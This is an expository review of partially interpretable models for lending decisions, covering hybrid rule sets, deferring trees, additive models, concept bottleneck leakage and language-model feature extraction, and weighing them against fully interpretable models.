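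On the census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, two rules with nine conditions in total covered 71.6% of people. One of them predicts a lower income for people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work less than 40 hours a week and aren't married to a civilian spouse. The hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the black box. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 end points also reached 85.0%, and it classified every case without a black box. The hybrid's advantage over the tree was that its readable part was shorter.

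Increasing the rules' coverage affected accuracy differently across datasets. On the census data, accuracy hardly changed until the rules covered about half of the cases. On data from a study of young people exposed to violence, accuracy rose slightly as coverage went up to 80% and then dropped quickly. On two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police searches, accuracy fell with every increase in coverage. A bank can't know in advance which pattern its data will follow, so it has to train models at several levels of coverage and compare them.

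The documentation should also compare the hybrid with fully interpretable models. Wang and Lin applied their method to records of 12,907 patients to predict cardiovascular disease. A weighted sum of 19 characteristics predicted better than some of the hybrids, even though those hybrids sent some of their cases to a black box. Nobody comfortable reading a weighted sum would choose those hybrids, but they would still be worth considering for the people who find a list of rules easier to follow.

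### Which part to train first

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) points out that earlier methods all trained the black box first and then fitted rules around it. The rules can correct the black box, because its mistakes are known when the rules are fitted. The alternative is to train the rules first and then train a black box specifically for the cases they don't cover. This lets the black box specialize in the hard cases, but neither part can correct the other's mistakes, because the division of cases is already fixed.

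A black box trained only on the leftover cases might have too few to learn from. Ferry and colleagues therefore train it on all the cases but give the leftover ones more weight. An error on a leftover case counts 2.7 times as much as one on any other case at a moderate setting, and 7.4 times as much at a stronger setting. With one type of black box, the stronger setting improved accuracy on the leftover cases in 93% of the experiments, by up to 2.3 points. Too much weight could do harm when the rules covered nearly everything and few cases were left.

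They also found that coverage was hard to control with earlier methods. When they ran Wang's 2019 version of hybrid rule sets several times with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that guide the search, coverage varied widely. Small changes to the settings could also have large effects, and on census data coverage jumped from zero to about 50% at one point. Companion rule lists, a 2020 method that produces a series of models with increasing coverage, were easier to control but still erratic. On reoffending data, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

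A bank that retrains its model every year with the same method and settings could find that it can now explain far fewer of its decisions. One likely cause is that very different rules can score almost equally well, so chance determines which ones the search finds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes such near-ties as normal for real prediction tasks, where there is rarely a single best model.

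Ferry and colleagues' own method, HybridCORELS, replaces the random search with an exact one and lets the user set a minimum coverage. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the fewest errors that any longer version of each unfinished list could make. If that number is too high to beat the best list found so far, the method discards the unfinished list and all its longer versions without examining them. If the search runs to the end, the result is provably the best list that meets the minimum coverage, but only on the training data and among lists built from a fixed set of 230 to 300 candidate rules. When the rules come first, the proof also assumes that the black box will make no avoidable errors on the remaining cases.

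The researchers tested both training orders on three datasets with three types of black box. HybridCORELS matched or beat the earlier methods except on employment data, where training the rules first did worse once coverage went above 85%. On two of the three datasets, the hybrids covered about 70% of cases and were as accurate as the black box alone. Coverage on new cases was very close to coverage in training.

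One of the hybrids for the employment data has only four rules, which decide 73% of cases. The first rule predicts that older women don't have a job. A lender's lawyers would spot a rule like that immediately, but the black box that handles the other 27% may well rely on the same pattern without anyone noticing.

### Can a hybrid beat its own black box?

On the reoffending data, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone. In one example, three short rules about age and earlier offences covered 43% of people, and the hybrid was right 68.1% of the time. Simple rules can improve accuracy because they are less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

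Ferry and colleagues support this idea with a theorem about how well hybrids perform on new cases. Suppose the division of cases between the two parts is already fixed. Let C be the coverage, M the number of training cases, S the number of rule models that training can choose from and B the number of black boxes. The chance that training picks a hybrid with an error rate above ε is at most

B × (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + S × ((1 − C) + Ce^(−ε))^M

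plus two corrections that matter only when coverage is close to 0% or 100%. The part with B in front is a limit on the chance that a bad black box gets through training without a single error. With probability C, a training case goes to the rules and reveals nothing about the black box. Otherwise it tests the black box, and a bad one passes with probability at most e^(−ε). The part with S in front does the same for the rules.

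Higher coverage leaves more cases to test the rules but fewer to test the black box. The limit is therefore tightest at an intermediate coverage, which the researchers call a "sweet spot". The best coverage is lower when the black box is more complex, because it then needs more cases, and higher when there is more training data.

The theorem is weak support for using a hybrid in practice. It assumes that some hybrid among the candidates makes no errors, which no lender can expect. It also doesn't establish that a hybrid beats a black box. At zero coverage the limit is greater than 1, and therefore uninformative, only because the proof allows for untested rules that no case will ever reach. Ferry and colleagues warn practitioners not to take coverage values from the theorem. The improvement they measured is better evidence, but it was consistent on only one of their three datasets and appeared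 mainly when they trained the rules first.

### Decision trees that defer

A deferring decision tree uses a few questions to sort loan applicants into leaves marked "approve", "decline" or "defer". Schwartz and colleagues compare three ways of building such a tree. The simplest, CART-and-convert, first grows a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly chooses the question that best separates good loans from bad ones. It then marks some of the finished tree's leaves "defer".

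As in the loan example, a leaf should defer if the black box's error rate plus λ is lower than the tree's error rate. Suppose 200 past applicants reach a leaf marked "approve" and 30 of them defaulted, so the tree is wrong 15% of the time. If the black box is wrong for 8% of them and λ is 0.05, the sum is 13% and the leaf should defer. If λ is 0.10, the sum is 18% and the tree should keep the decision. Each leaf can be decided separately, so this takes almost no computing time.

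CART-and-convert grows the tree without using the black box, whereas PI-CART uses the black box from the start and may choose a question because the answer separates applicants for whom the black box is reliable from the rest. PI-Branches searches for the tree with the best combination of accuracy, coverage and size. Schwartz and colleagues expected CART-and-convert to serve only as a simple baseline.

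PI-Branches did about as well as the other methods. The researchers scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, and the averages across 15 datasets ranged from 84.8% to 85.4%. Gaps on individual datasets reached 10.9 points, but the large gaps occurred only on small datasets, and no method was consistently best. PI-Branches had a clear advantage on some artificial puzzles in which no single question is informative alone, but the researchers left these out of the average.

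Two of the 15 datasets concern consumer credit. On 690 credit card applications, all the methods gave identical results. On a German dataset of 1,000 loans, CART-and-convert and PI-Branches each produced a tree that decided 46% of cases and passed the rest to the black box. Each combination was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a tree that decided every case and 74.7% for the black box alone. The test set had only 300 loans, so the difference between 75.7% and 73.7% is six loans.

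PI-Branches ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, including one with 10,459 home-equity applicants, a small number for a bank. For now, most lenders would have to use one of the quicker methods. Exact methods may become more practical, however. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers for one common type of exact optimisation have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

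Whether the readable part is a tree or a list also seems to make little difference. Frost and colleagues compared their lists with deferring trees and found that the lists did better on seven of 13 datasets and the trees on four. But they compared one list with one tree on each dataset, often at very different levels of coverage. On a spam dataset, for example, the list was right 94.4% of the time and covered 91% of emails, while the tree was right 95.1% of the time and covered 3%. Schwartz and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal coverage and found no real difference. On the four largest datasets, the gap was never more than 0.4 points.

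They also offer a theoretical explanation for the success of CART-and-convert. Suppose that CART has found the best possible tree that never defers, that this tree has an error rate of R, and that the black box is equally accurate for every group of applicants. Then, at any limit on deferral, the converted tree's error rate is at most R(1 − 2R) above that of the best possible deferring tree. This bound is largest when R is 1/4, where it equals 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

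To derive the expression, let d be the loss from deferring one case, which is the black box's error rate plus λ. The converted tree's loss is at most R, because it could defer nothing, and at most d, because it could defer everything. In any leaf, the more common answer is wrong at most half the time, so deferring can't reduce the leaf's loss to less than 2d times what it was. The best possible tree's loss is therefore at least 2dR, as long as d is below one half. The gap between these bounds is widest when d equals R, where it is R − 2R², or R(1 − 2R). The limit becomes somewhat looser if CART's tree isn't quite the best or the conversion isn't perfect.

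Schwartz and colleagues conclude that cleverer methods have limited room for improvement. But 12.5 points is a lot for a lender, since the hybrid in the loan example was only 0.6 points less accurate than the black box. The limit also grows when the black box is more accurate for some groups than for others. In the loan example, the rules alone had an error rate of 13.6%. If no better tree exists, the expression comes to 9.9 points. The black box got 7% of the easier loans wrong and 14.5% of the harder ones, and this unevenness adds at least another 1.8 points. The total of 11.7 points is more than the hybrid's error rate of 10.6%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a deferring tree that makes no mistakes. The case for the simple method therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

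The simple method can also fail in practice when the black box is much more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a bank's black box is excellent for applicants who share their account transactions and no better than guessing for everyone else, and that sharing transactions has nothing to do with whether people repay. CART would have no reason to split on sharing, because it doesn't help to separate good loans from bad ones. A deferring tree should split on it, so that the bank can defer the applicants who share their transactions to the black box and use the tree for the others. Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure, and both PI-CART and PI-Branches clearly outperformed CART-and-convert on it. They haven't found a real dataset where this happens. Before choosing the simple method, a bank can make a rough check by comparing the black box's error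 rates across groups of applicants, including groups that are equally likely to repay.

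## Models that explain part of every prediction

A deferring model gives some applicants a complete reason and others none, so a bank may prefer a model that tells every applicant something. The bank can split each score into contributions that people can read and a remainder that they can't. Or it can use a network to turn raw material, such as bank statements, into named facts and then apply a readable formula to those facts. Either way, the explanation gets worse as the score depends more on the unreadable part, and that dependence is harder to measure than the share of applicants who get a complete reason from a deferring model.

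### One curve per feature

An additive model gives each feature, such as income or debt, its own curve. It scores an applicant by adding up one value from each curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces the idea to the generalized additive models that Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. A scorecard is a coarse additive model that uses steps instead of curves.

For example, an applicant might start with 610 points. Her income of £24,000 adds 5, her debts of £9,000 subtract 30, and her six years in the same job add 25. Her final score is 610, above a pass mark of 600. Anyone can check the sum, and a validator can inspect the whole model by looking at each curve once.

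Separate curves can't express the fact that £9,000 of debt is a heavier burden on £24,000 a year than on £90,000. An explainable boosting machine deals with this by adding terms for selected pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting value, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features, which software can draw as a heat map. If the surface for income and debt subtracts another 15 points, the applicant's score drops to 595 and the bank declines her.

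*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation. It builds a boosted-tree ensemble but restricts which features each tree can use. Training takes one feature at a time and fits a shallow tree, using only that feature, to the model's remaining errors. After many rounds, all the trees for a feature such as income add up to a single curve, which people can read instead of the trees. An algorithm called FAST selects the most important pairs of features, and training fits a surface for each pair. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) explains the general principle that limiting the depth of the trees limits how many features can interact. If a tree makes at most two splits before reaching a prediction, at most two features can interact in it.

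Nori and colleagues call the result a "glassbox" because every term is visible and the terms add up exactly to the score. But 20 features have 190 possible pairs, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned for these pairs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. A validator could then trace a score through the heat maps but could not tell whether they made sense. Koike restricts every surface to one simple shape, a smooth hill that may be steeper on one side. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

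A simpler remedy, used in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), is to train the full model first and then have experts prune or extend it, with some loss of accuracy. Another, used in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), is to cut the number of features. On loans from the platform Lending Club, a readable model with a small subset of the features performed about as well as a black box using all of them.

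Models that combine only single-feature curves and pairs cannot capture effects that depend on three or more features together. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) reports tests on artificial data in which the researchers chose how many features interacted. In one series, the explainable boosting machine's normalised error rose from 0.10 with two interacting features to 0.98 with three, when effects of three or more features accounted for 88% of the variation in the target. The limitation mattered less on real data. A method that allows larger combinations cut the error by 32% on a dataset about airfoil noise and by 24% on one about energy efficiency, but by less than 4%, or not at all, on five others.

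### A remainder from boosted trees

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) puts all the interactions between features into a single black-box term instead of choosing pairs. In the paper's example, a model predicts that someone earns $150,000. It attributes $40,000 to a doctorate, $80,000 to a computer science degree and $20,000 to working in California. The remaining $10,000 comes from the combination of features, and the model can't assign it to any one of them.

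In symbols, the prediction is f(x) = g(x) + κ(x), where g is the sum of the curves and κ (kappa) is the remainder, the output of an ensemble of boosted trees. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a further function converts the sum into a probability. Training looks for the g and κ with the lowest value of

average loss of g + κ on the training cases + λ₁J₁(g) + λ₂J₂(κ)

The penalty J₁ keeps the list of features short. Each feature's curve is a weighted combination of standard pieces. J₁ takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared weights, then adds up the results for all features. Because the weights of one feature are under the same square root, training tends to set all of them to zero together, which removes the feature from g. The penalty J₂ limits the trees by counting their leaves and adding the square of the value in each leaf, so it penalizes large corrections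 more than small ones.

Each round of training adjusts the curves while the trees stay fixed, then adds a tree fitted to the remaining errors. An infinite λ₂ removes the remainder and makes the model purely additive, while an infinite λ₁ removes the curves and leaves only the black box. Wang and colleagues chose the values of λ₁ and λ₂ that predicted best on held-out data, a criterion that does not favour a small remainder.

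A π-score measures the balance afterwards. It is the R² of the additive part divided by the R² of the whole model, where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. The table gives results for five of the eight datasets. Its first four columns of figures show relative error, which is 1 minus R², so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

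| Dataset | Additive model alone | Boosted trees alone | PIE | PIE's curves without the remainder | π-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.675 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.672 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.833 | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.891 | 0.20 |
| Parkinson's | 0.076 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.107 | 0.90 |
| Crime | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.778 | 0.24 |
| Blogs | 0.595 | 0.371 | 0.492 | 0.756 | 0.47 |

PIE performed similarly to boosted trees on most of the datasets and clearly worse on the blog dataset. Its π-score ranged from 0.20 on the energy data to 1.00. A score of 0.20 means that the curves supply only a fifth of what the model explains, so calling it "largely interpretable" on the energy data would overstate how much of it can be interpreted.

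Wang and colleagues attribute low scores to tasks on which additive models do badly. This explanation fits the energy data but not the crime data, where an additive model trained alone had an error of 0.091, nearly as good as PIE's 0.077. Curves could have captured almost all of the predictable variation, but they contributed very little to PIE's predictions because the trees had learned those effects instead. Nothing in the training objective prevents this, since a tree that splits on one feature learns the same kind of effect as a curve. The crime scores varied a lot between test runs, so the exact figure means little, but the gap between what the curves could have contributed and what they did is too large to ignore. A bank with a low π-score should train a plain additive model before concluding that it needs a black box.

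Asashiba and colleagues avoid this problem when they split up the predictions of an existing black box. They require each pair effect to average zero at every value of either feature, so whatever one feature can explain by itself goes into that feature's curve. They also report the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the readable terms don't explain. The π-score concerns variation in the outcomes instead, and the difference matters if the question is how the model behaves.

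Giving the applicant a shorter list of reasons can leave more of her score unexplained. When Wang and colleagues allowed at most eight features in the curves, accuracy hardly changed, but on a dataset about an electricity grid the π-score fell from 0.82 to 0.33.

### Does a remainder bother people?

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 57 people, including students of computer science, statistics and business. Everyone saw a linear model with seven features and a PIE model with six features and a remainder that made up 10% of the prediction. Each person also saw a third model, chosen at random, which was either a PIE model with a 40% remainder or a linear model with 14 features. They rated how easy each model's prediction was to understand and explain, on a scale from 1 to 5.

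The differences were small. People rated the model with the 10% remainder about as easy as the seven-feature linear model and somewhat easier than the 14-feature one, even though the 14-feature model had no unreadable part. Ratings fell when the remainder grew to 40%, and one complaint was that the model seemed "vague and not as trustworthy".

The survey is decent evidence that people accept a small unexplained part in a prediction, but weak evidence that they can use the part that is explained, because respondents did not have to predict an output, spot an error or decide whether to appeal. In the British experiment on credit disclosure, seeing the lending rule raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

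The journal version, *PIE*, published in the INFORMS Journal on Computing, defends withholding complicated calculations that users may not need, on the premise that interpretability doesn't require exposing every detail. This is reasonable for someone who wants a general idea of how the model works, but much less so for an applicant whose loan depended on the withheld calculation.

### Testing the π-score on individual decisions

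A model whose additive part has an R² of 0.54 and whose total R² is 0.60 has a π-score of 0.90. A vendor could fairly say that this readable part supplies 90% of the model's explanatory power. If a bank uses the model and approves anyone who scores above zero, an applicant who gets +0.3 from the additive part and −0.5 from the remainder scores −0.2. The bank declines her, though it would have approved her on the additive part alone.

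The letter she receives could make matters worse by giving a misleading reason. Her +0.3 might consist of +0.4 for income and −0.1 for a short time in her job. A bank that lists the largest negative contribution would tell her that she was declined because of her job history, even though she had enough points after that deduction.

Such cases needn't be rare, because R² is based on squares. If training fits both parts by least squares and the remainder is uncorrelated with the additive part, each part's variance, as a share of the outcome's variance, equals the R² it contributes. Here that is 0.54 for the additive part and 0.06 for the remainder. The typical size of each part is the square root of its variance, so the remainder is typically √(0.06/0.54), or one third, as large as the additive part, although it contributes only one ninth as much R².

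We can then estimate how often the remainder reverses a decision if we assume that the two parts are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that the pass mark is the average score. The share of reversals is the angle whose tangent is one third (about 18.4 degrees) divided by 180 degrees, or roughly 10% of applicants. Real scores won't follow these assumptions exactly, and a pass mark far from the average would change the figure, but a model with a π-score of 0.90 can still produce many unexplained refusals.

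A bank can run the model on past applications with and without the remainder and count the decisions that change, rather than rely on such estimates. It can also store both parts of the prediction for every applicant, which shows how much the curves explain in each case. In one Parkinson's case that Wang and colleagues present, the remainder was only 0.011, so the curves explained nearly all of that patient's prediction.

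A cap on the remainder, like the 30-point limit in the earlier scorecard example, gives a stronger guarantee. If an applicant's additive score differs from the pass mark by more than the cap, the trees cannot reverse the decision. The share of such applicants is comparable to the coverage of a deferring model. PIE penalizes large leaf values, which discourages large corrections but does not cap them. The bank can still calculate a limit on the finished trees' total correction by adding up the most extreme leaf value in each tree. With hundreds of trees, this limit may be too loose to be useful, and the bank would then have to impose a cap itself.

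### Named concepts between the data and the decision

Additive models need meaningful features. Nobody can interpret a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a scan, or for the 300th word of a bank statement. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because the second of its two models uses only concepts that people have named and labelled. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tests the design on 36,369 data points from knee x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

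If such a model wrongly marks a teacher's income as irregular, a loan officer can correct the entry and the second model will recalculate the score. Designers value this ability to intervene as much as the explanation.

Both benefits depend on the concept scores meaning what their names say. Often they don't. Suppose that the network rates irregular income at 0.81 for people it expects to default and at 0.79 for similar people it expects to repay. Both numbers look like "yes, irregular", but the second model can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it for a single concept as

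I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, Y is the outcome, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the score predicts the outcome better than the concept itself could. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where the score for irregular income also carries information about, say, late rent.

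*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the problem on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer, so a model that could use only the concepts should do no better than chance. Accuracy was high with soft concepts (scores on a continuous scale) but fell to about 0.5, the chance level, with hard concepts (yes or no).

A concept model with leakage mixes the unexplained part of its prediction into its concept scores without declaring it, whereas PIE reports that part as a separate number. A validator can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining, as in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). The shuffled labels carry no information about the images or the answers, so if the retrained model is still accurate, its accuracy must come from something other than those labels.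 In that paper's leakage tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, while a popular type that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

### What the bird tests found

Papers differ on whether rounding every score to yes or no prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines hard concepts, trained separately from the final task, as free of leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had already raised doubts that rounding was enough. The best evidence comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, in which Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the bird photographs known as CUB-200, which cover 200 species.

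In the first test, the best model trained to name the species from the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph was right 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for concept models that use the same 112 attributes are routinely more than 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and some annotations are wrong, but the gap is very wide.

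Much of it comes from the training labels. To reduce noise, researchers usually replace the annotations with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same attributes, even for legs hidden behind a branch. These labels match what the annotators saw in only about 82% of cases, so a network that predicted what was visible would score about 82% on concepts. The models in the audit scored about 95%, which was only possible if they recognised the type of bird and filled in its usual attributes.

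Rounding the concept scores to yes or no doesn't prevent this. With the species-level labels, the rounded concepts from one common design still identified the species 69.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the continuous scores, because the concepts had become a code for the species. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, so that it couldn't process the whole bird at once, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores dropped from 72% to 43%.

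They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In a concept embedding model, which keeps extra internal information alongside each score, the score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. Corrections are unreliable for the same reason. If the beak score actually tracks the species, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the second model a number that means something else. A bank could run a similar test by deleting the salary payments from a statement and checking whether the "irregular income" score changes.

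*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that confining a model to its listed concepts can make it much less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be useful when the list is incomplete, but they demand that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts. This seems the least a regulator could ask for in credit decisions, since a bank that gives "irregular income" as its reason is making a factual claim about the applicant.

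These findings bear on the bird experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, in which a decision tree classified 57% of the cases and deferred the rest. The tree uses at most eight yes-or-no questions per case, which allows 256 end points, enough for 200 species. It used hard concepts, whereas the concept model whose accuracy it matched used soft ones. Deferred cases go to a separate network with 22.2 million parameters that works directly from the pixels. For one kingfisher, the tree made a prediction after questions about the colour of the bill, upperparts and back. For a second kingfisher, the first four answers were the same but the back was grey, and the tree eventually deferred the case.

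The tree's path is a sufficient explanation, but a network estimates the answers along it, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that a path can misdescribe the bird even when the species is right. If their concept network learned from the usual species-level labels, its "grey back" answer may partly mean that the bird looks like a belted kingfisher. The 57% would then be a poor measure of how often the tree's stated reasons are visible in the photograph.

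### Language models that extract the features

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used a language model for the first stage, which can answer questions about a document without anyone labelling thousands of examples. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds a decision tree that branches on plain-language questions. *Rule Forest* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions about company founders' profiles and counts the favourable answers, weighting each equally.

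Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, apply the idea to credit. A language model generates ten yes-or-no questions to use as features and answers them for each applicant, and logistic regression learns a weight for each answer. The language model is then given the cases the regression got wrong and the features that were useless, and it generates replacements. On samples of 500 home-equity borrowers, the final regression was right 69.0% of the time. When the same language model judged the borrowers directly, it was right 50.7% of the time on a balanced test, because it labelled about four in five of them as risky. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and far from the best available in late 2026, so the comparison shows little about what stronger models could do.

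The second stage is very readable because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 combinations, and the bank could print the formula's decision for every one. The credit features are thresholds, such as using more than 40% of available revolving credit. The language model is unnecessary for these after training, because an ordinary program can compare a number with 40 without error. The design makes more sense for letters, notes and statements, where there is no such number to compare.

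In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for five yes-or-no questions that would predict brain injury from the notes of children who came to hospital with head injuries. The first attempt reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that it ranked a child with a brain injury above one without in 92% of pairs. Clinicians then read the five questions. One was whether the note mentioned a particular coma scale, which reflects how staff write notes. Another was about a brain bleed, which doctors normally know about only after a scan, but many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes.

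The team removed those children and reworded the questions. The AUC fell slightly, to 0.90, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant keeping the faulty version. Later checks showed that the model did much worse at one of the two hospital sites, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.93 at the other. Giving both sites equal weight raised the lower figure to 0.80. People found serious faults by reading five lines, which is good evidence for a readable second stage.

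It also qualifies a claim in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adds concepts from clinical notes to a model for diagnosing lung injury. The paper argues that these concepts carry less risk of leakage because a language model produces them from the text separately. This removes one route for leakage, since a language model that isn't trained on the outcome can't learn to encode it in its answers. But the outcome may already be in the text, as it was in the notes about head injuries.

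How the language model gets from a document to "yes" remains opaque. Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated extractor can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend validating the extracted answers separately from the final predictions. If each of ten answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right for only about 60% of applicants. A supplier's update to the language model could also change the answers without changing the formula the bank documented.

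A bank can measure these errors by having staff answer the same questions for a sample of documents, and repeat this after every update. It can also show applicants the answers. An applicant who reads that her income is irregular can check that against her payslips, but she cannot check a remainder of −0.5 that way.

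## Choosing between full and partial interpretability

A partially interpretable model is a compromise, so a bank should first work out what stops it from using a model that people can follow from beginning to end. The obstacle may be that a readable model would make more mistakes, which is the reason usually given, or it may be the effort of finding a good simple model, the form of the data, a vendor's secrecy or the bank's reliance on a general-purpose model. A partially interpretable model solves only some of these problems.

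### Obstacles to a fully interpretable model

Good simple models can be hard to find because there are so many candidates. With 30 characteristics on the application form, there are more than a billion ways to choose which ones to use. Vidal and Ferry note that many of these searches are NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

For most lenders, computing time is not a good reason to choose a partially interpretable model over a fully interpretable one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with a limit of five minutes per model. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. A bank that retrains its credit model once a year can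 wait five minutes. It may have more trouble finding analysts who know how to build such models, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concedes that many organisations have none.

Photographs, scans and free text are a more serious obstacle. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepts in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* that readable models may not be feasible for classifying images or recognising speech. Rudin describes a network for reading chest x-rays that went wrong by learning to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of x-ray machine. A model that is interpretable by stage makes sense for data like these, but a lender that scores only application forms doesn't need one.

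A supplier can prevent full interpretability by keeping its model secret for commercial reasons. COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. According to Rudin, the product's documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. A bank that relies on a secret model needs a different contract or supplier. Putting a few rules in front of the model doesn't explain its decisions in the cases that the rules don't cover.

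A bank may also want to use a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table of data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a way to replace the last step of such a network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted towards an applicant's score, and how much. On 55 datasets, the altered model was right 82.88% of the time, within 0.2% of the original. However, the network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and people cannot interpret how it does so.

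### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She claims that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the black box, and that simple models usually predict about as well as black boxes when the data are structured and meaningful, as on an application form. She also claims that people can find mistakes more easily in an interpretable model, which matters most when a mistake could make someone lose their home or freedom.

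Her case against explanations is partly that, logically, every real explanation must be wrong somewhere. If one matched the black box perfectly, it would itself be a readable model and the bank could throw the black box away. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and a reader can't tell who they are.

An explanation can predict a black box's output well and still be false. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because the correlation of race with age and criminal history could explain the finding.

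Recent measurements support her. When Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt black-box scores from explanations, using one curve per characteristic, the SHAP version reproduced 80% of the variation in the scores and the LIME version 54%. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76%. The test detects only what separate curves can express, which puts SHAP at somewhat of a disadvantage because it gives each person their own values. Still, someone who learned how the model works from SHAP charts would miss about a fifth of the variation in its scores.

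However, an incomplete account of a model can still be true, which weakens the logical argument. A bank can tell an applicant, "You would have been approved with £1,000 less debt," and check this by running the model again. Rudin's better objection is that such a statement doesn't help anyone take account of facts that the model lacks. COMPAS, for instance, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to allow for themselves. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just signed a permanent contract can see on a scorecard how many points she lost for her old temporary job, but would have to guess with a black box.

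Longer questionnaires are more likely to contain data-entry errors. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. With three entries per form, about 3% would.

She considers two rules that regulators could adopt. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. That prediction depends on the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model, because even the stronger rule would allow a black box that performs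 better.

### How much accuracy a simple model loses

Selbæk and Hammer compared four types of black box with simpler models on public datasets. The average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model with one curve per characteristic, and 0.883 for a linear model. Out of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case, the additive model therefore put 100 in the wrong order, compared with 83 for the black boxes.

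This gap is small but real, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute it to interactions between characteristics. It could be larger for a bank that picks the best black box instead of an average one, or smaller because an additive model can include selected pairs of characteristics. None of the data concerned lending. The researchers left out the German loan dataset because most of its columns hold yes-or-no values, which makes it useless for comparing curves.

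The same experiment also provides good evidence for Rudin's position. A predictor built only from SHAP explanations of the black boxes scored 0.895, slightly less than the additive model. A bank that uses SHAP charts to interpret a black box gets the black box's better predictions, but its staff understand no more than they would with an additive model, and their understanding is only approximate.

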